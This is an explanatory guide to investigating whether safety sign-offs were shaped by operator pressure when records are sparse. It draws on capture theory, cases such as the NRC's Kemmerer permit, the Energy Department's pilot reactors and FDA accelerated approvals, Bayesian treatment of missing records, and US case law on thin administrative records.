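# How to check whether a safety approval was free of operator pressure when few records were kept

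## What a safety sign-off is and how an operator can influence it

A safety sign-off is a formal decision, by a named person or body, that a hazardous product or activity is safe enough to proceed. Nuclear regulators sign permits for reactors, aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, medicines agencies approve drugs, and AI companies clear new models for release. The operator is the company or government agency that wants the approval and stands to gain from it. It usually also supplies most of the evidence for the decision.

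Operators try to influence safety sign-offs, mostly by legitimate means. Sometimes they go further, and a watchdog, a court or an outside auditor later has to work out whether the approval was based on the evidence or on the operator's wishes. They would naturally start with the approval file, the documents that a regulator or company keeps as the official basis for the approval. Some files are too thin for an outsider to tell who made the decision, what evidence they relied on, what contact they had with the operator beforehand and what objections they overruled.

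### One approval, from application to signature

In March 2024 a subsidiary of TerraPower, an American reactor developer, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026), the application ran to 14,000 pages and followed years of meetings, including training sessions that the company held with the regulator. The operator therefore supplied the evidence and also taught the reviewers part of the technology. Neither was improper, because nobody else knew the design.

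The NRC's staff accepted the application in May 2024 and finished the technical review in under 18 months, nine months faster than they had first estimated. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts who advise the Commission, also examined the application and selected parts of the staff's evaluation. It completed its review at a meeting on November 5 and 6, 2025, according to its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025). On December 1 the NRC (2025) announced the staff's conclusion that no safety aspect ruled out a permit. The staff then sent the matter to the commissioners, with drafts of the permit and the record of decision already available.

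The commissioners could have overruled the staff. Stein explains in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that under US law only the commissioners may license a reactor, though they have no authority to refuse one that meets the stated requirements. On March 4, 2026, they voted unanimously, in a 26-page order, to let the agency's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation issue the permit. An investigator would want to know which official signed for that office, so that they could interview that person.

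The public can read much of this. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the permit, the order, the safety evaluation and the environmental study, with a reference number for each. But these are finished documents, and even thousands of pages of them might not show that a reviewer raised an objection partway through and a manager talked her out of it.

### Who holds the pen

At Kemmerer, the regulator signed the safety approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works the same way. The drug company runs the trials, and government reviewers decide whether to approve the drug.

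Aviation often uses delegated approval, in which someone on the operator's payroll signs on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to set up internal units whose members do certification work for it. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has required the FAA to approve new members of these units itself and barred it from delegating that choice to the manufacturer. Delegated approval lets people with the relevant expertise sign, but their pay, promotion and daily working relationships depend on the organisation that wants the approval.

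Most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, approve their own releases. A release approval is the company's decision that a model may be used, inside the company or outside it. The same management employs the people who test the model, sets the launch date and decides whether the test results are good enough, and usually no outside official can stop the launch by refusing approval. "Pressure on the individual signer" describes the risk in this arrangement much better than "regulatory capture", since there may be no regulator to capture.

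### Capture, the lasting condition

The best-known statement of the modern theory of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He meant commercial benefits: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices. One of his tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railroads ran mostly short hauls, for which trucks competed best, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become the standard citation for the idea.

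Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference because almost any rule benefits somebody. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition is deliberately strict and excludes cases where a regulator favours industry by mistake, from inertia or because industry is right. They accept that a test this demanding, with an equally demanding standard of proof, will miss some real cases.

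Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees, and that a weakly captured regulator still does the public more good than no regulator. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms want less regulation and get rules or enforcement weaker than the legislature intended. Stigler worried about capture in the opposite direction. Because "the public interest" is hard to define, Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to measure it is by the statutes Congress has passed. This is workable for a safety approval because the statute and its regulations usually state what the applicant must show.

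Influence does not have to involve money. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes regulators who come to share the industry's outlook because they see its people as their own kind, as their superiors in status or as part of their social circle. He draws on experiments in which people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. He also tells of a visit in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to a stranger he took for one of the visitors. The stranger, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that a shared outlook decided the outcome, because an official who holds a belief for social reasons can nearly always give a respectable technical reason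 for it too.

There is better data on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulator and industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, studied over a million US patent applications and found that examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents received about 25% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality, and the leniency disappeared in recessions, when the firms were not hiring. Nothing in the data suggested an explicit bargain, and examiners only needed to know which firms might later hire them.

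The evidence from drug review is more mixed. Yang (2023), in *The FDA Revolving Door*, linked 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 applications and identified 142 reviewers who left for pharmaceutical firms that had submitted drugs in the period. The drugs that senior leavers had approved drew more reports of harm after reaching the market. Junior leavers spent longer on their reviews, apparently to show employers their ability. Reports of harm are a rough measure of a review's rigour, and Yang does not claim to know the net effect. Both studies give an investigator a reason to look harder at certain decisions. However, *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, states that capture is a theory about institutions and that a career move does not show that any individual behaved improperly.

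If governments come to regulate AI closely, the regulators may be especially vulnerable to capture by the industry. AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as favouring capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

### Undue pressure, the single act

Undue pressure is an attempt to make a person sign, or stay silent, for reasons other than the safety evidence. It can happen just once, in an agency that is not captured, and an attempt that fails still counts. An operator may not need to pressure a thoroughly captured agency, because its staff already want what the operator wants. An investigator therefore can't rule out capture from a lack of threatening messages, or establish it from a single threatening phone call.

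US aviation law has a usable definition of improper pressure on a safety sign-off. After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with employees who sign for the FAA. Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, interference includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would take as intended to sway the signer improperly. It also includes giving the signer other duties that conflict with the approval work, even without hostile intent. The first part sets a high bar, and a manager who pleasantly remarks every morning that the whole programme is waiting for one signature would probably not meet it. The reporting process is also weak, because signers report interference to an office of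 their own employer, which investigates before informing the FAA.

Most contact between operators and regulators is neither capture nor undue pressure. Lobbying is lawful and aims at the rules, usually for a whole industry. Technical exchange is often indispensable, even when it looks bad from outside. For instance, ProPublica found that a 10-page NRC guide on extending reactor licences endorsed a 245-page guide by the industry's trade group. Critics saw this as the industry writing its own rules. The trade group answered that the NRC reviews its drafts completely, often changes them and has the final say. An NRC spokesman said the agency regularly turns down industry requests that lack proper support. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a reviewer can judge which fits better by checking how often the agency has changed the industry's text, and on which points.

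Cases are harder to judge when officials and an operator work out together how an approval might succeed. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaques in the brain, a stand-in for benefit to patients. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, officials seem to have devised that route with the manufacturer, Biogen, despite statements to the contrary before the agency's advisory committee. Officials routinely discuss evidence with applicants, but telling the outside experts one thing and then approving the drug on another basis needs an explanation.

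### How pressure reaches the signer

The most common way to influence a sign-off is through its schedule. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) adds that limits on the fees the agency can recover enforce those deadlines, so a slow review costs the regulator income. Deadlines are lawful, and a fast review can be a good one; the NRC credits its speed at Kemmerer to a core team and extensive audits of the applicant's work. The check needs to establish whether reviewers dropped questions because of the deadline.

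Both the company and the regulator can have money at stake. Each day's delay in approving a drug costs its maker about $1 million on average, according to a figure Yang cites, so the company has a strong motive to push. The regulator may depend on the same company for its budget. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that industry paid for 27% of the FDA's spending on scientific review of drugs in 1993 and 75% in 2017. Such fees make the agency's managers care about keeping applicants content, though they do not buy a particular decision.

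Career prospects can directly influence the person who signs off. A government reviewer may be swayed by the prospect of a later job in industry. For an employee who signs under delegated approval, or inside an AI company, the operator already controls the next promotion, which can influence the decision without anyone mentioning it.

Control of information is harder to see, because the signer may feel no pressure. The operator chooses which tests to run and which results to emphasize. It can leave information out or supply too much. Kwak describes the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's work on "information capture", in which interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions that it must by law consider. Much depends on whether the regulator can check for itself. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026), reported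 an NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%. The agency defended the cut by saying that plants had become safer and that mature programmes produced few findings. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that the agency had found problems the plants had missed, some significant for safety.

The last route is through the reviewer's political superiors, which an operator with friends in government can use without contacting the reviewer. In June 2025 the White House dismissed an NRC commissioner whose term ran to 2029. Soon afterwards, according to Stein, an administration official at the agency reportedly said that the NRC would "rubberstamp" reactor designs the Department of Energy had already approved. Stein thinks that the NRC has never been wholly independent of presidents and Congress, and that this need not be a problem as long as nobody can push through a project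 that fails its safety review. Pressure from above does reach technical staff. In a mid-2000s survey of FDA scientists, summarised in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, 18.4% said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

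### Who can check afterwards

Several kinds of organization review safety approvals after they are granted, and their legal powers differ widely. The table describes the usual arrangement in the United States.

| Body | What it can compel | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, the watchdog office inside an agency | The agency's own records; documents from outsiders, by subpoena | Most cannot force outsiders or former staff to testify; none can cancel an approval |
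| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | The executive branch may resist, and enforcement is slow |
| Court | The agency's record, sometimes further evidence; it can strike down the approval | Someone with a right to sue must bring a case, and judges normally keep to the agency's record |
| Accident inquiry | Whatever its founding law allows; the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and records | It starts after the harm, and the Board can only recommend |
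| Third-party auditor, independent of operator and regulator | Only what a contract or statute grants | An operator that hired the auditor can often narrow the job or end it |

A thin record hinders some of these bodies more than others. An inspector general can question agency staff, provided the office remains independent, which is not always secure. A court that considers only the record has fewer other sources of evidence, as does anyone who challenges a licence before the agency itself. New NRC hearing rules, published in November 2026, eliminate the file that staff used to compile for such hearings and confirm that parties need not disclose certain internal communications, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Checks before sign-off would also shrink under a rule described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).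 The rule would limit the reactor safeguards committee to reviews the agency considers legally required, starting in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first.

### A sound result and an independent decision

In the fall of 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down, but senior officials held off. When workers examined the reactor the following February, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the vessel's steel, leaving a thin layer of stainless steel to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to save the owner money. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report and said the agency had had adequate technical grounds, as ProPublica recounts.

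Meserve's reply does not rebut the finding, because an official can have adequate technical grounds for a decision and still make it for another reason. The hole shows how dangerous the delay was, but it does not establish the motive for the decision, since people acting honestly on incomplete evidence also get things wrong. The inspector general's evidence about motive would have been just as strong if the steel had turned out to be intact.

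An investigator has two jobs. The first is re-performance, which means redoing the safety assessment independently to see whether its conclusion holds up. The second is to find out how the original signer reached that conclusion, and it is necessary even when the reactor, drug or model proves safe. Most people who rely on a sign-off cannot repeat the analysis, so they trust it on the assumption that the signer would have refused if the evidence had been worse. That assumption is wrong if the signer was under enough pressure to sign anyway.

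## Deciding what a missing record can prove

Before opening an approval file, an investigator needs to decide what they must establish and how sure they must be. Investigators who put off this decision may end up choosing a standard to fit the evidence they have. A one-in-five chance that an operator pressured a reviewer may be enough to justify some interviews. A watchdog will usually want the claim to be more likely than not before publishing a finding that it happened. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and the US Justice Department's inspector general uses it when judging whether staff committed misconduct. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

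### What an investigator has to show

Carpenter and Moss set a three-part test for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

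People who allege capture often show that the industry had a motive but not what it did, because its actions are hard to document. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them arguing a few days earlier, when the argument only makes him a suspect. They also discuss a letter from 1892 in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one interested man expected. Carpenter and Moss consider the American airline regulator of the 1970s the closest to a proven case, but they think that even in that case nobody has fully established the industry's part in causing the shift in regulation.

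The test looks for a repeated pattern, so it needs adapting to a single sign-off. The statutory safety standard can stand in for the public interest. The shift is a change from what the reviewers would otherwise have decided, such as a draft refusal that became an approval without new evidence. The industry's action is a contact, threat or inducement that reached the signer before that change. An investigator who alleges only an attempt at undue pressure does not need to prove a shift.

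The investigator also has to exclude other explanations. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that studies of capture rarely do this, even though a regulator may side with a company because their interests coincide or because the regulator reasonably considered the company's circumstances. Four innocent or partly innocent explanations are worth checking when there are few records.

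A record may be missing because safety statutes leave room for judgment, and an experienced reviewer may legitimately accept an argument without writing down why. If so, the same reviewer has probably accepted similar arguments from other applicants. Overwork can also leave gaps, but it should make every file from the same office and period thinner, including the refusals. The NRC lost over 400 people after January 2025 and hired nearly 60 in the following year, according to ProPublica, so thinner files from 2026 would not be surprising. If the record was misfiled, it still exists elsewhere, perhaps in a reviewer's mailbox or in the operator's copy of the minutes.

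Political pressure is the hardest kind to distinguish from operator pressure, because both lead to rushed approvals and gaps in the record. The operator may also have asked the politician to step in.

### Four kinds of missing record

A missing record can suggest quite different things depending on whether nobody made it, someone deliberately avoided making it, someone destroyed it, or its holder will not release it.

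If nobody made a record, its absence is weak evidence unless a rule or habit called for one. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions adequately, but it does not require minutes of every meeting. The investigator therefore has to find out what the office normally wrote down.

A missing record is more suspicious if staff deliberately avoided making it. If they moved a discussion from email to the telephone, or told the note-taker to stop, someone probably expected the record to cause trouble. But they may have been worried about leaks, lawsuits or embarrassment, even if no operator had put pressure on anyone.

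The timing of a record's destruction is usually the best evidence of why it was destroyed. Many organisations delete messages automatically after a fixed period, but deleting them by hand the day after a complaint arrives is much harder to explain as routine.

A withheld record is the least informative about pressure, because agencies and companies withhold documents for many reasons. It is also the easiest gap to fill if someone has the legal power to read the record. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of gap they have found. For example, in November 2026 the reactor company Oklo announced that the US Energy Department had cleared its test reactor in Texas for unrestricted operation. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) found no announcement by the department and no date for the decision. The department may well have a complete record internally.

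### The Energy Department's pilot reactors

Several of these gaps can occur together, as in the pilot programme that includes Oklo's reactor. In a May 2025 order, the president complained of "overregulated complacency" in nuclear power and instructed the energy secretary to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal that each reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The department did not choose the projects until August 2025, so the instruction to approve came before the applications.

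The department regulates these reactors itself, and many of its rules are internal directives, called orders, that it can change without public comment. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported for NPR that officials had rewritten more than a dozen orders and cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the text. The new orders reduce record-keeping duties and drop the requirement for a designated engineer responsible for understanding each critical safety system. An investigator would therefore have fewer documents to read and fewer obvious people to interview.

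Ten companies in the programme received the new orders before the public knew they existed. The Department of Energy, quoted in NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security standards. Agencies often consult companies on drafts, and nothing obliged the department to consult anyone else. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and no draft marking. One of the orders, the department's *Facility Safety* (2025), gives August 2025 as its approval date, and the department made the set public only in early 2026.

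For decades the department had required operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they were already below the legal limit. The energy secretary approved the end of that principle in a memo of January 2026, but Brumfiel found that officials had apparently begun removing it from the orders by the previous August. The memo therefore can't be a record made at the time of the original decision, and an investigator would ask for earlier records. The department told NPR that its standards on the principle had not changed, even though the principle had been removed from the orders.

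The most quoted evidence of people deliberately avoiding records comes from a meeting at Idaho National Laboratory in the summer of 2025. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, was leading a discussion of reactor licensing when staff raised radiation exposure from test sites. He replied that perhaps 70 people lived near the Utah site. A staff member objected that there were lots of babies, and another joked that the residents had "been downwind before". Then someone said, "This is why we don't use AI transcription in meetings."

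The remark suggests that at least one person present knew how the conversation would look in writing, but it is weak evidence of anything more. ProPublica does not name the speaker, who may also have been joking, and offices have ordinary reasons to avoid automatic transcription, including confidentiality and errors. Somebody also kept a record of the meeting, which ProPublica's reporters read. According to that record, Cohen told the group to assume that the NRC would do whatever the department told it to do. His statement is far more useful to an investigator than the remark about transcription. It is evidence of political pressure, but it does not show that a company was behind that pressure. Cohen did not answer ProPublica's requests for comment. The department said it was committed to the highest safety standards.

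The Department of Energy still requires records. Its standard for approving these reactors, *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), calls for a safety evaluation report. It also forbids companies to substitute their own rules for the department's procedures on employee concerns and differing professional opinions. The department's contract for the Idaho site still lists its general order on records management.

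Under the standard, reviewers' objections may never appear in the final file. Reviewers have 45 days to approve a safety document or send significant comments, and they may give the company draft comments for "early resolution". If the final file contains no objections, the reviewers may have had none, the company may have fixed the problems, or somebody may have persuaded the reviewers to drop their objections. Some data also "may not be classified as federal information" under the standard, so it could be unavailable through a public records request. An investigator should ask both the reviewers and the company for the draft comments.

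On the published evidence, the programme meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The standard gives a measure of the public interest because it requires these facilities to provide a reasonable expectation of adequate protection, in line with the Atomic Energy Act. There is good evidence that the rules became looser. An order that had prohibited most discharges of radioactivity into public sewers now only advises operators to avoid them. It is debatable whether some of the changes were a shift away from the public interest. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office until 2024, agrees with many in the industry that the principle on minimising doses was worth reconsidering, though she wanted the public to have a say in the changes.

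Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the presidential orders. Documents seen by ProPublica show that leaders of many nuclear companies received advance drafts and a chance to suggest edits. A department memo cited savings of $1–2 million per reactor on shielding as a reason to relax radiation limits, so the companies also stood to gain. But a president who wanted reactors running by Independence Day could have made the same changes on his own. To show that the companies influenced the orders, an investigator would need their suggested edits and the next draft. None of this shows that anyone pressured the official who signed for a particular reactor.

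Supporters can point to three reactors that met the deadline by the start of July 2026, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which defends the programme as a way to find design faults in prototypes before they become expensive. Patel (2026) reported a fourth in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*. Small test reactors at low power may also warrant shorter safety files than commercial plants. However, a new rule lets companies reuse analysis and data from such projects when they apply for commercial licences, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. To do that well, its reviewers will need to know which of the department's conclusions were backed by a full record.

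### The Starship reports

The reports on SpaceX's Starship rocket are a simpler case because everyone agrees that they exist. Starship broke apart on its seventh and eighth test flights in 2025, scattering debris over the Caribbean, and its ninth flight also ended in a mishap. When ProPublica requested the reports on all three flights, the FAA released them with the vast majority of the text blacked out, partly because SpaceX had objected to releasing material it considered proprietary.

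The FAA withheld SpaceX's estimates of where the debris fell. Before the ninth flight, the agency had nearly doubled the area it closed to aircraft in advance. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said this made sense only if the agency had judged the earlier margin inadequate. He added that without the estimates, nobody outside SpaceX and the FAA can check whether the pattern is improving.

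These redactions are poor evidence of undue pressure. US agencies routinely consult a company before releasing its confidential documents, and companies object whether or not they have anything to hide. SpaceX gave the FAA its report on the seventh flight two weeks after the explosion, so the agency had a record made close to the event. The company's objections affected what the public could read, but that doesn't show that the company influenced the decision to let the next rocket fly. An inspector general could investigate that decision by reading the unredacted reports and comparing the debris estimates with the closed areas. A journalist can only report that outsiders can't make this comparison.

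### Putting odds on a gap

How much a gap in the records proves depends on how often the same gap occurs when nobody has applied pressure. Bayes' rule updates the odds of pressure by multiplying the odds estimated before looking at the file by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of pressured approvals that have the gap divided by the share of ordinary approvals that have it.

Suppose that operators pressure the signer in 10% of approvals, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that minutes of an important meeting are missing from 60% of the pressured approvals and 24% of the ordinary ones. These figures are assumed only to show the arithmetic. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 24, or 2.5, so when the minutes are missing, the odds of pressure become 2.5 to 9, a chance of about 22%. That is more than double the original 10%, but an innocent explanation is still more than three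 times as likely as pressure.

A manager may also have replaced the lead reviewer shortly before the decision. If this happens in 40% of pressured approvals and 5% of ordinary ones, it is eight times more likely under pressure, and it raises the odds of pressure to 20 to 9, a chance of about 69%. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary approvals.

| Approvals with these features | Pressured | Ordinary | Chance of pressure |
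|---|---|---|---|
| All approvals | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Minutes missing | 60 | 216 | 22% |
| Minutes missing and lead reviewer replaced | 24 | 11 | 69% |

The 69% is right only if the clues are independent among both ordinary and pressured approvals, meaning that within each group, a file with missing minutes is no more likely than any other to have had a change of reviewer. In real offices the two often occur together, because a short-staffed team forgets to keep minutes and also reassigns its reviewers. Suppose that, among ordinary approvals with missing minutes, 15% had a change of reviewer instead of 5%. The 11 ordinary cases in the last row become 32, and the chance of pressure falls to about 43%, so an investigator who had treated the clues as independent would have reported pressure when it was less likely than not.

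Clues can overlap in other ways. Two witnesses may have heard the story from the same colleague. A complaint may be why the investigator chose to examine this approval, in which case it has already raised the starting odds and should not count again.

The office's habits matter just as much. If it normally loses the minutes of only 3% of meetings, the same gap has a likelihood ratio of 20 and by itself raises the chance of pressure from 10% to 69%. If the office has stopped taking minutes altogether, every file will lack them, and their absence proves nothing about any one file. When a rule stops requiring a document, as happened when the Energy Department cut record-keeping duties, the document's absence from one reactor's file becomes much weaker evidence. The investigator may then learn more by asking who proposed the change to the rule.

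Nobody knows what share of approvals operator pressure has influenced, so the answers are rough. An investigator can try several starting figures for that share. If a conclusion holds at both 5% and 20%, it doesn't depend much on the guess.

### How US courts treat a thin record

American judges start by assuming that officials did their jobs properly. The Supreme Court applied this presumption of regularity in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), when it assumed that an official who had authorised the sale of seized German patents knew the relevant facts. A challenger needs clear evidence to overcome the presumption, and a missing memo is rarely enough.

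The presumption does not allow government lawyers to supply better reasons later. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency itself relied on. In that case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had misread the precedents it cited when it stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganisation. The Commission then reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. An agency that loses under *Chenery* may therefore issue the same approval again with a fuller explanation.

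*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a decision made without written findings. The transportation secretary had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if there was a feasible and prudent alternative. In court, the government relied on sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected them as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review of the full record that had been before the secretary. It said the trial judge could question the officials who took part if that record did not explain the decision.

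The Court set a much higher bar for questioning officials about their reasoning when they had made formal findings at the time. The challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Awkwardly, this protects an official who signs a page of bland findings better than one who writes nothing.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) narrowed the opening further. A federal banking regulator had refused to charter a new bank and explained why in a brief letter. An appeals court wanted a fresh trial. The Supreme Court held that the letter, though curt, gave a reason, and that the trial judge should test that reason against the existing record. If the explanation was too short for that, the judge should get a fuller one from the agency through sworn statements or testimony. So when an explanation is thin, the court will normally ask the agency for more detail rather than let the challenger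 search its files.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the most useful of these cases for someone who suspects that the stated reason is false. The commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had approached other departments to find one that would request it. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the explanation was contrived, and it sent the decision back. It also said that judges may not overturn a decision merely because an administration's political priorities influenced it. A challenger to one of the pilot reactors would therefore need to show that the safety reasons in the file were not the real ones, since proof that the White House was in a hurry would not be enough.

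A court can reject an unexplained approval without deciding whether anyone pressured the signer. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, thinks courts are poorly suited to judging capture and inspectors general have better tools for tracing an industry's influence, though he worries that inspectors general are too busy. An inspector general can also interview agency staff, as the NRC's did over Davis-Besse, without first needing a showing of bad faith.

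### When a court may assume the worst

Judges are more willing to draw conclusions when a party has made evidence disappear. In the English case of *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them at trial, and the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting.

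Modern American law is stricter about what courts may infer from lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, not merely that it was grossly careless, before presuming that the lost material was unfavourable or telling jurors that they may presume so. Federal courts disagree about whether lost paper and physical evidence require the same finding of intent, and some have accepted less.

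The rule does not cover a conversation that nobody recorded, because there was nothing to preserve. Staff who keep transcription switched off may breach some other duty to make a record, but they have not destroyed evidence. *Chenery* and *Overton Park* apply only to government agencies, so no court will send a company's approval of its own product back for better reasons. But a company that can foresee a federal lawsuit over the product must keep the messages it already has. If it deletes them to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company.

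## Comparing approval files to find gaps and outliers

An inspector general or auditor can compare a suspect approval file with many others from the same office, while a court sees one approval at a time, and only if someone sues. The comparison requires a list of what each file should contain and a group of similar approvals to score against that list.

### Turning a rule into a checklist

The list should come from the rule in force on the day of the decision. Otherwise the investigator faults officials for not meeting a standard that didn't apply at the time. For the FDA, the rule is section 10.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. It covers every significant decision and makes the employees handling a matter responsible for keeping its file complete.

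| What the rule requires in the file | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| The basis for the decision, including reviews, letters, consultants' opinions and minutes of meetings | Whether there are minutes for every meeting that other documents mention |
| The recommendation of each responsible employee, supervisors included | Whether every discipline signed one, and whether a supervisor who departed from it gave a reason |
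| Significant disagreements and how officials resolved them | Whether the objection appears in the objector's own words, with an answer |
| A date, a signature and the names of everyone who received a copy | Whether the dates fall before the decision |
| No changes to a document once its author has signed it | Whether later revisions are in new documents |

The rule also lets any FDA employee working on a matter write a memo of their own views, which must go in the file, so employees can lawfully put dissent on record. Documents outside the file have "no status or effect". Under the companion rule, FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions*, a senior official who reviews a decision must work from the file and send any new information back down for reconsideration. A gap in the original file can therefore carry over into the agency's review.

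A simple scoring scheme gives two points for a full record made at the time, one for a partial record or one written later, and none for a missing record. Items that don't apply stay blank. Two people should score each file separately, without knowing which approval prompted the inquiry, and then compare scores. They should keep the score for each item as well as the total, because one missing dissent matters more than ten missing cover letters. They should also note who wrote each document, since minutes drafted by the operator are weaker evidence than minutes drafted by the regulator.

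The comparison files should come from the same office and period and involve products of similar difficulty. A file from 1996 will usually be thinner than one from 2021. Proportions are safer to compare than raw counts, because a difficult application generates more meetings and more paperwork.

### Twenty-four accelerated approvals

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, made this kind of comparison in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025). Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The approval of aducanumab by this route in 2021 had caused an outcry, and the inspectors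 wanted to know whether other approvals had the same problems.

The FDA's main drug centre had approved 278 drugs this way since 1992. The inspectors chose 10, including aducanumab, because people they interviewed had called those approvals concerning. They picked another 14 at random from the remaining 268. They asked the same three questions about each file. Did the company and the FDA keep to the original plan for analysing the trials? Did reviewers or outside advisers disagree about whether to approve? What meetings did officials hold with the company, and how did they record them?

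Three of the 24 drugs stood out. Aducanumab raised concerns on all three questions. Eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raised concerns on the analysis plan and on disagreement. Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC), which doctors gave to prevent premature birth, raised concerns only on disagreement. FDA reviewers had doubted HPC's evidence through three rounds of review before they all agreed to approve it in 2011, leaving most of their remaining concerns for the confirmatory trial to resolve. That trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew the drug in 2023.

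The inspectors did not judge whether any of the 24 approvals was right. The work plan, HHS OIG's *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, excluded any assessment of the science. According to the final report, the FDA has wide latitude, so it can depart from usual practice without breaking any law. HPC's later failure does not show that its approval was improper, because the pathway accepts that some drugs will turn out not to work.

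The files mentioned 152 meetings between the FDA and the companies. Half had full minutes, 26% had a short summary, and 24% were only mentioned. For example, one reviewer noted that a follow-up meeting took place on February 2, 2012, to discuss leftover items, but the file gave no further details. FDA policy did not require formal minutes of every meeting, so a bare mention isn't necessarily a breach, but it leaves an outsider unable to tell whether the meeting mattered.

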